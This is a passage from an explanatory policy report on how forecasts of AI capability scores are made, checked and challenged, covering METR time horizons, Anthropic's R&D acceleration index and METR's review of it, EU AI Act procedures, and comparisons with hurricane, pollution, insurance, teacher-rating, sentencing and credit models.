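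Reacting to the latest result is risky too. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. With a few weeks of the year left, the 27 hours reported in November is much closer to her original forecast, although the harder tasks make this comparison tentative. A trigger would swing in the same way if a single noisy measurement could move it.

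A separate index shows how a change in training method can break a trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Extending the old trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162, which the old trend would have reached roughly three years later.

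The old trend's 90% range failed much sooner. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored more than three points above its upper limit. Epoch AI drew this range in hindsight, using models released as late as February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had less data and probably a wider range. Even so, the miss shows that an interval can fail when new models differ from the old ones. A rule could require the developer to suspend a predictor and fall back on direct testing as soon as a result lands this far outside the predicted range.

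### When the score does not track the danger

A safety margin allows for errors in predicting the score, but not for a gap between the score and the ability the rule is meant to control. That gap can be much larger than the forecast error.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models do on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The benchmark figures come from converting Epoch AI's scores into METR-style horizons, which adds error, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But these problems would have to be very large to account for all of a 33-fold gap.

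METR would expect some gap because its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. It describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. It has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

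A measured horizon can also understate what agents can do. Cotra points to agents with a measured horizon of about 12 hours that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. These projects had very precise specifications, so the agents could keep checking their own progress. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and may not extend to other work.

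A rule-writer should therefore consider how closely the dangerous task resembles those in the benchmark. Someone breaking into a computer system usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so a benchmark of checkable tasks may measure that risk fairly or even understate it. Planning an original research programme is much less like the benchmark tasks, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can do it.

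An average score can also hide what a model already does reliably. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the dangerous task is one the agent always completes, a threshold at a 50% success rate triggers too late, however accurate the forecast. When a danger depends on a few specific tasks, the rule-writer should set a separate threshold for those tasks and measure the forecast error on them.

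## Making a forecast open to challenge

A safety margin allows for ordinary forecasting error, but it doesn't help much when someone left out an awkward run, mistyped a constant or stopped a calculation too early. Outsiders can catch these mistakes only if they have something to check and someone is required to listen to them.

### What a challenger needs

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score 51% on a test where a duty starts at 55%, and a former employee thinks 58% is more likely. To get anywhere, the former employee needs:

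- the data, meaning the past runs behind the forecast (including any the developer left out) and the plan for the new model
- the method, in enough detail to repeat it
- the ability to rerun the forecast with something changed
- a stated reason why the developer trusted this forecast
- a forum, meaning someone with power over the duty who has to answer
- a remedy, such as a corrected forecast, an early test, or a rule that the duty applies during the dispute

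The rule sets the forum and the remedy for a challenge, so these can be the same for a formula and a network, but the other requirements for a challenge differ between the two.

| Need | Formula | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Often a few dozen runs; Bhagia and colleagues used 16 small models | Usually many more; NeuNeu learned from 144 runs and NCPL from 3,225 |
| Method | The equation, unrounded constants and the fitting procedure | The code, the trained network and its training settings |
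| Rerun | A calculator for the forecast, a short program for a new fit | Seconds on a laptop for NeuNeu, and about two hours on one chip to retrain it |
| Reason | The developer can point to a constant or a run | The developer can show how the forecast moves when an input changes, but not why |

The formula looks better on every row of the table, but the table assumes that the developer releases everything. A public network is easier to check than a formula fitted to secret runs. Formulas still have a practical advantage, because a company might agree to publish 16 small runs but refuse to publish thousands.

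Even researchers who mean to be open often leave out too much. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omitted details needed to repeat the work, and that different choices about these details can lead to different conclusions. A rule-writer could use its reporting checklist to define "the method".

### Rebuilding a scaling law from a chart

Outsiders can sometimes check a formula even when its owner releases very little. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how to divide compute between model size and data. Two of the methods agreed, but the third, fitting the loss law to their runs, gave a different answer. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to find out why.

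Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the data from the more than 400 original runs. But the paper included a chart with a dot for each run, whose position gave the model's size and compute and whose colour gave the loss. They converted the chart into a file that listed every dot's coordinates and colour, and worked out the numbers from those. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They got 245 runs this way and excluded five that had very little training data for the size of the model. Including those five did not change the main conclusions.

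They then refitted the law. The first equation below is Hoffmann's, with extra digits that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source file, and the second is the new fit:

$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Even without the rounding error, the original law fitted the data clearly worse than the new one. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original law predicts a loss of 1.92 and the new one predicts 1.97. That difference changes the predicted score on the introduction's invented four-choice test by about 4.6 points where the test is most sensitive to loss, which is nearly all of a five-point safety margin.

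The old constants also implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chinchilla would have had about 37 billion parameters. But Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, and the new fit supports their choice.

An attentive reader could also have noticed, without any data, that one of the reported intervals was too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about fifty times as wide. Because intervals narrow only with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that one as narrow as Hoffmann's would take about 600,000 runs.

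One of Hoffmann's lead authors later explained both problems. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it found the best constants. To estimate the uncertainty, the team had refitted the law many times on resampled data. The program stopped early each time, so the constants barely changed and the interval was far too narrow.

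If Hoffmann's team had used a network trained on secret runs, outsiders would have seen a similar bug only as somewhat worse forecasts and could not have traced the cause. This is good evidence that formulas are easier to challenge. But the correction came two years after the original paper, which is longer than many leading models stay in use. It also depended on a chart that happened to contain the data and on authors who chose to reply. The correction had little practical effect, because Schaeffer and colleagues later confirmed Hoffmann's main advice.

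The corrected forecast was still imprecise. At 10^26 operations or more, the best ratio under the new fit could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A company that relied on the original interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

### A public method with private data

Anthropic's capability index is about as simple as the loss law, but outsiders can't check it in the same way. The company introduced it in April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The index is a version of Epoch AI's, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale using an equation like this:

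$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - H)}}$$

C is the model's ability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together gives every model an ability score, even those tested on only some of the benchmarks.

Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting the ability of its best models against time and drawing two straight lines, one up to a chosen breakpoint and one after it. The later slope divided by the earlier one shows how much faster ability is rising. Anthropic uses data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks. Anyone can repeat these steps with public benchmark scores, but they will get different numbers because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal.

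The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the breakpoint. With the same data and method, the lowest ratio is just under Anthropic's policy threshold of a doubling, and the highest is more than twice that threshold.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the new model well, and only a handful of models to draw the lines through. It said that its greatest uncertainty was which benchmarks to include, since a different reasonable selection could change the result. It tested this by removing groups of benchmarks and found the ratio fairly stable. Sceptics would most want to repeat this test, but they can't because the benchmarks are secret.

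### Whether AI caused the rise

A ratio above two would not have been enough to cross the threshold, because only acceleration caused by AI counts under the policy. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking AI was not the cause.

Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. It gave external reviewers more detail, but the card's section on external testing covers what the model could do and includes no reviewer's verdict on whether people or AI had produced the gains.

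Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, a point readers can judge for themselves. But this means the index can never show that the newest model speeds up research, so the index alone is a poor basis for a duty that should start before a model does so.

Readers can partly check the argument about productivity. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up much less. It estimated that the speedup was less than twofold, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 40-fold gain that doubles the pace implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then speeds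 up progress by only about 1.3 times. A critic who thinks the exponent is 0.5 would calculate a twofold speedup. The argument therefore depends on the exponent, and Anthropic didn't publish its estimate of the exponent or the evidence for it.

Anthropic staff made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. The company looked into these claims and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. It acknowledged that following up only positive claims introduced a selection bias.

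Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It conceded that it was "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. A challenger could therefore read many of Anthropic's reasons but had very little of the data behind the most important ones.

### Later readings of the index

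Anthropic has updated the index with each major release. The table gives the figures that it first published for each model.

| Model | Index (95% interval) | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, highest version | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | Above the old trend, but not because of AI |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Same distance above the trend, so no compounding acceleration |
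| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | No further change in slope, though "not conclusive" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | The April jump was a one-time event |

A single jump is plausible. If AI were speeding up its own development, each new model should pull further away from the old trend, and Anthropic argued in June that Mythos 5 had not done so. But the intervals overlap too much for a few more readings to settle the matter, and Anthropic was right to be cautious about Opus 5.

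The figures also change after publication, because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the score for Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5. That 1.8-point drop is well within the error bars, but it is most of the 2.4-point gap that had separated Mythos 5 from Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 is also slightly behind Opus 5 on the original figures but slightly ahead on the refitted ones. An outsider would need the June version of the data to challenge a reading from June.

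### Showing the evidence to a few reviewers

A developer that won't publish its data can still show it to an independent reviewer. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer sees and is allowed to say afterwards.

METR's early reviews were limited. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little other evidence. According to Anthropic, METR said it would need more time and information to make a more confident assessment. For Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access. Anthropic published METR's findings, along with METR's warning that it had not aimed to verify compliance with any threshold. METR also suspected that the staff estimate of a fourfold productivity gain in April was too high.

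From August to October 2026, METR did something much closer to an audit of Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

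According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, or 2.4 times at the top of the interval. So even METR, which had far more access than the public, couldn't rule out either figure.

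These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's account of a single jump. A sudden step in the middle of a period makes a straight line fitted to that period steeper, even if the pace is the same before and after. METR needed other evidence to tell a single jump from a sustained faster pace, and much of that evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

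METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. This is a good model for other reviews because readers at least learn where the gaps are.

The access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no outsider could have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that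 "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could publish this disagreement, but the decision remained with Anthropic. On 9 November, four days after METR's reports came out, the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again judged its model to be below the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he had no more power to reopen the question than METR did.

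### Contesting a forecast in the EU

The EU AI Act provides a forum and a remedy for challenging a forecast, at least when a provider uses forecast benchmark scores to argue that its model is an exception to the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission strongly advises the provider to also describe the model's design, size, data, training methods and likely tools. With these details, officials could at least check whether the model resembles the runs behind the forecast.

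The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a forecast whose range includes the scores of leading models should fail, whether it comes from a formula or a network. Promising good safeguards doesn't help either, because the question is what the model can do.

If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider can also see its file, apart from confidential material. The Commission then gives reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Officials can fairly easily explain why they trust a formula by citing the runs and constants that persuaded them. If the forecast came from a network, they would have to rely mainly on how well the network had predicted the capabilities of similar models.

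The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission decides, so a provider gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. But the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A model that scores far above its forecast looks like a clear case for this, although the guidelines don't mention it.

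A separate procedure covers models the Commission designated on its own initiative. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

Third parties have far fewer ways to challenge a forecast. Only the provider gets the hearing, access to the file and the reasons. A rival, a researcher or a worried employee has no right under the guidelines to see the forecast or to receive an answer. They could take their concerns to the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which can prompt it to designate a model. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets companies that build products on a model complain about infringements by its provider. It also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see that a model is missing,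 but not whether a forecast is the reason.

A provider has both the incentive and the right to contest a forecast that overstates its model's capabilities. It has no reason to contest one that understates them, which is the more dangerous error, and the people who might object can't see the forecast. Only the Commission and the panel can object. Publishing a summary of each accepted forecast, with its error on past models, would help correct this imbalance without revealing much about how a company trains its models.

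### Readable models and test records

The wider debate about black boxes is over whether outsiders need to understand a prediction to dispute it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case that they do in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She criticized the practice of using an opaque model and then adding a simpler one to explain it. She argued that if the explanation always matched the original model, nobody would need the original, and that if it sometimes doesn't match, people can't tell when to trust it.

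Rudin also disputed that opaque models are usually more accurate. She found that simple models often do about as well when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age. For many problems, a large number of different models predict almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. Rudin reasoned that such a large set is likely to include a simple model. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder proposal was that anyone introducing a black box should report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

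The philosopher Alex John London replied to this line of thinking in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and evidence that it worked justified them in doing so. London argued that careful testing can justify an opaque model in the same way. On this view, a challenger can ask for all of a network's past forecasts and the results, look for the kinds of model it gets wrong, and try it on their own runs, all without finding the faulty step inside it. A bug like the one in Hoffmann's fit could show up in such a record even if nobody identified the cause.

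Rudin's stricter proposal is hard to apply to capability forecasts because it is still unclear whether a formula performs as well as a black-box model. NeuNeu had the advantage of early scores, and NCPL's network beat a formula on larger models only when the two were combined.

London's argument has a different problem. A drug trial can include thousands of patients who resemble the next one, but developers have done so few runs at the largest scale that the forecasts that matter most to a scaling commitment have been tested least. The argument is much more convincing for a network that makes frequent short-range forecasts, for example between rounds of testing, because results come in quickly and the next case is similar to the last.

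Readers can understand a formula without knowing whether to believe its result. The Rashomon effect applies to formulas too, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines it in the estimation of scaling laws. Anthropic's three breakpoints are a small example. Anyone can follow how each one produces its ratio, but this doesn't tell them whether to believe 1.86 or 4.3. They do learn that the answer depends on the breakpoint, so they can ask the company specific questions, including whether it chose the fit that suited it.

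Rudin's milder proposal seems more useful here. A developer that relies on a network's forecast could also publish a formula's forecast, with a separate error record and trigger for each. When both forecasts are on the same side of their triggers, a challenger has little reason to worry about how the network works. If the network's forecast is below its trigger and the formula's is above, the developer should have to explain why it believes the network. Better average accuracy would be a weak reason unless the average included models close in size to the new one.

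## How other regulators let outsiders check a model

Insurers, factories, schools, courts and lenders all use predictive models that most of the people affected can't inspect. In some of these fields, experts must approve a model before anyone relies on it, while others leave it to people harmed by the model's output to challenge it afterwards. Prior approval can protect people who never learn that a model affected them, but it takes time and expert staff. Relying on challenges takes little effort until someone objects, but it works only if somebody has both a reason to object and enough information to make a case.

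### Hurricane models in Florida

Severe hurricanes are too rare for Florida home insurers to set prices from past claims alone, so insurers use computer models that simulate thousands of storms and add up the damage. Private companies own most of these models and keep the details secret. In 1995, the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of officials and experts, to decide which models are good enough. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, insurers filing for a rate change must use methods or models that the commission has accepted, and may not adjust the results.

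The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) publishes the standards for hurricane loss models in six groups, from meteorology to software. A model fails if a majority of commissioners vote against it on any one standard. Before the vote, the company that submits a model explains in a public document how it meets each standard. Outside experts under contract to the state then visit the company, where they can read the source code, the claims data and every trade secret. They also make the company run the model in front of them, so that it can't retune the model to produce results they will like.

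The experts may not tell the commissioners any secrets they learn. The company presents those itself in a closed meeting, where it hands out 18 numbered copies and collects them before anyone leaves. The commissioners vote in public. The company can also strike trade secrets from the experts' public report. If the experts dispute that a passage is secret, the passage goes into a sealed envelope, which staff open at the closed meeting. The company therefore controls much of what the public reads, but it can't keep a disputed passage from the commissioners.

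Verisk, which sells one of the models, went through an inspection in March 2025. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025), nearly 50 people took part on Verisk's side, facing five experts and an observer. Verisk had filled in its original forms using the wrong set of historical storms, and had sent corrected versions a few days before the visit. The experts asked, for example, why expected losses had fallen in Broward County but risen in the counties around it. Verisk replied that two hurricanes in 2022 had raised the storm frequency in neighbouring counties, while other areas had gone two more seasons without a landfall. To learn more about the order of the steps in the wind calculation, the experts checked the source code and found that it matched the documentation. They didn't reach agreement in the four days planned,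 and finished by video a week later.

METR's review of Anthropic is the nearest equivalent in AI, but the Florida commission can also refuse to accept a model.

The commissioners work unpaid, and the state's hurricane catastrophe fund pays for their expenses and staff. Delay is a bigger drawback than expense. The commission adopted its current standards in October 2025, companies had until November 2026 to apply, and the votes will come between May and July 2027. A company that fails and loses its appeal has to wait for the next set of standards. PropertyCasualty360's *Fla OKs EQECAT AIR Delays RMS 6.0 Model* (2007) describes how Risk Management Solutions withdrew a new model after the experts said it would not pass, and complained that the commission was not adapting to newer methods. Standards written in advance will tend to delay any unfamiliar kind of model, including a better one. However,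 under the 2025 standards, companies now have to document how they use AI to build their models, including the training procedures and how they measure its effectiveness.

Approved models can also produce very different results. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the models available to insurers often differed by as much as 50% in their projected losses. Insurers had to choose one model until 2023, but can now average several. The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, which is rather circular but hard to avoid when it could take decades of storms to show whether a model was right. Capability forecasts are easier to check, because the developer can test the finished AI model within months and compare its score with the forecast.

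A rule-writer could borrow the commission's treatment of later changes. A company that finds its clients are using a model that differs from the accepted one must report the difference without delay. A correction that changes the expected loss in any postal area by more than 1% falls into the most serious of three classes. Developers will want to refit capability predictors often, and a similar rule could determine when a refit needs a fresh review. The developer would run the old and new versions on the same past training runs, and a review would follow only if some forecast moved by more than a set number of points.

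Florida also paid for its own hurricane model, which the legislature commissioned in 2001 during a controversy over private models, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Public Hurricane Model Online* (2006). The state's insurance regulator can use it to review rates, and under the Florida Legislature's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers can see all its assumptions for a fee that covers costs. Its developers, in Florida International University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, present it as an unbiased baseline for checking "black box" models. They have an interest in saying so, but a regulator with its own model can notice when a private one gives strange answers, even if nobody can explain why. An AI regulator could similarly maintain an open formula, but it would need data from AI developers because there are so few public records of leading models.

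Policyholders can't inspect the private models, but the state's insurance consumer advocate represents them on the commission and can legally receive the trade secrets. Only companies whose models fail can appeal, so a homeowner who thinks the commission accepted a bad model can't. Outsiders can propose changes to the wording of the standards, but the chair can decline to put a proposal to the commission.

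Five of the panel's 12 seats were also vacant in November 2025, including those reserved for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. The remaining commissioners had to rely on the contracted experts in those subjects.

### A preferred model for air pollution

A company that wants to build a large factory or power plant in the United States may have to predict how much the site will pollute the surrounding air. As with an AI model that doesn't exist yet, nobody can measure this in advance. Congress called for consistent modelling in 1977, after industry and pollution agencies had asked for it, according to the preface to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2019). EPA therefore names preferred models. For pollution near its source, EPA (2024) prefers AERMOD, which uses information about the source, the weather and the terrain to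 calculate how a plume spreads. EPA publishes the code, so the company, the regulator and the neighbours can all run the same calculation.

Under EPA (2017), a company can propose an alternative model if its results are within 2% of the preferred model's, if measurements show that it performs better for the case at hand, or if no preferred model exists. In the last case, the guideline's main requirements are scientific peer review, a theoretical reason to think the model applies, adequate data and a suitable evaluation of its performance.

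EPA's *Demonstration of adequacy*, a regulation on state pollution plans, requires written approval for any substitute model, along with public notice and a chance to comment. Local residents can therefore object to the choice of model before the agency relies on it. People can also challenge the guideline itself. When EPA (2024) last revised it, in November 2024, opponents had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. This openness makes the preferred models slow to change, because the agency has to go through formal rulemaking each time. A company that wants to use a substitute must show that it works.

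This arrangement fits the choice between a formula and a network better than Florida's does. The public formula would be the default, and a developer could use a network if it had predicted better on comparable runs, without having to explain how it works. By contrast, a requirement for theoretical support would be hard for a network to meet and nearly as hard for a scaling law, which is only a curve fitted to data.

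The comparison fails because developers have much less data. Monitors near existing plants can record pollution every hour, whereas developers have few large training runs to test a predictor on. If the rule requires convincing proof that the network predicts better, the formula will usually win, even when it is worse, because there are too few runs to provide that proof.

### Insurance prices from decision trees

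US insurance regulators have had to decide what to do when a less readable model predicts better. Insurers traditionally priced car and home insurance with a generalised linear model, a regression formula that typically multiplies a base price by one factor for each characteristic of the customer. For example, a young driver might have a factor of 1.5, and a regulator can see that number and ask for evidence for it. Gradient boosting instead adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, so no single number gives the effect of being young. Chevalier and Côté (2024), in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, note that insurers increasingly use gradient boosting because it predicts better.

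Insurers adopted tree-based models before regulators were ready to review them. In *Random Forest Models*, Kloese (2021) told members of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators work together, that NAIC staff had already reviewed tree-based models and neural networks without guidance written for such models. The following year, NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) listed the information that a state might need to review tree-based models. For instance, a reviewer who can't read a variable's effect from a single factor can look at a chart of how the predicted cost changes with the driver's age when everything else stays the same.

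The regulators ask for information in stages. NAIC (2024) describes four levels of information. A state needs the third only if something has raised concerns, and the fourth only if the first three haven't resolved those concerns. This approach would suit AI forecasts well. A developer could routinely provide a forecast and its error record, and hand over individual runs or the trained network only when the record looked wrong.

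But outsiders gain little from these reviews. According to its review manual (NAIC, 2025), NAIC gives states a technical review through a confidential database but doesn't recommend accepting or rejecting the model. Each state decides for itself, and some are poorly equipped to decide. Hennosy, a columnist critical of the process, quotes NAIC as admitting that state departments lack "the necessary tools" to review predictive models effectively.

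In *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, objected that a draft of NAIC's guidance would make insurers show that each pricing factor was causal or at least intuitive. It argued that the law only required factors to predict losses. AI developers could make the same argument against any rule that favours a formula for being easier to understand, so anyone writing such a rule should state that being able to check a forecast is a separate aim from accuracy.

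### Secret scores for teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in practice it removed 20 to 25% of them each year. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), in a case the teachers' union brought in 2014.

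Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. SAS kept its equations and code secret from the teachers and from the district, which never audited the scores. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert saw much more of the code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district would not have promptly corrected even a proven mistake. It said it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change every other teacher's score.

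The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. Like the controllers, the teachers needed a way to test the result for themselves. The court said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and keep the trade secrets protected, and it did not order SAS to reveal anything.

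The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge them. The law lets governments use "blunt tools", and the court was in effect willing to tolerate a poor model as long as someone could check it.

American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said* reports that the district settled later in 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's conditions. But the case had taken three years, and the district had stopped calculating the scores a year before the ruling. A challenge that slow would be useless against most capability forecasts, because the developer would have released the model long before the challenge was decided.

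### A sentencing score in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more tolerant of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

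Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record that went into them. Neither he nor the judges could see how the tool weighted them, because the company that made it treated this as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence, but said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other reasons for a sentence. Wisconsin could keep using COMPAS, but sentencing reports had to carry warnings about the tool, including one about the secrecy. The warnings are hard to act on, because judges can't tell from them whether the score in front of them is too high or too low.

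Much of the difference between the two cases is in how far the score decided the outcome. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described COMPAS as a "non-determinative factor". Houston's school district argued that its scores, too, were only one factor, but the court didn't believe it, given the district's targets for removing low-scoring teachers.

AI developers could make the same argument. If a company says that it considered a forecast along with expert judgement and other evidence, a critic who finds an error in the forecast hasn't shown that the decision was wrong. A reviewer should ask what the company would have decided if the forecast had been on the other side of the trigger.

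### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders can use secret scoring models, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons, and a low score isn't specific enough. The official commentary on the rules suggests one way to find the reasons, which is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. If those people averaged 40 points for length of credit history and the applicant got 15, a short credit history would probably be one of the reasons.

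The lender doesn't have to reveal the model or explain why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice is easy to provide. It can reveal a wrong entry in the applicant's credit record, but it can't show that the whole model is badly calibrated, because no applicant sees anyone else's results. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself and remained in force in 2026.

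The EU's Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might help.

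Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were trade secrets. The court said that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The dispute was over a €10 contract and had already involved an order from the Austrian authority and proceedings in several courts, so few people would pursue such a case without outside support.

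Both credit rules are for people with no technical training, but the people who challenge capability forecasts would mostly be experts, who can do much more with a formula than a phone customer can. The explanation the EU court suggested would also work for a network. For example, a developer could state how much higher the early test scores would have had to be for the forecast to reach the trigger.

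### Who would object to a forecast that is too low

The teachers, Loomis and the phone customer all knew that a score had counted against them. When an AI developer's forecast is too low, nobody notifies the people at risk, who may include almost everyone, and they can't tell that a safeguard is missing until something goes wrong. They would also struggle to use the Houston ruling, because due process limits governments and gives nobody a claim against a company that misapplies its own voluntary policy.

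If a US authority halted a training run because a secret network predicted dangerous capabilities, the developer could argue, like the teachers, that it had no way to check the result. It would have far more money than the teachers did, as well as its own data. The possibility of such a challenge is a good reason for an authority to use a predictor that the developer can rerun. But because the developer is the party who could bring the challenge, this right, like a provider's rights under the EU AI Act, would mainly help to correct forecasts that are too high.

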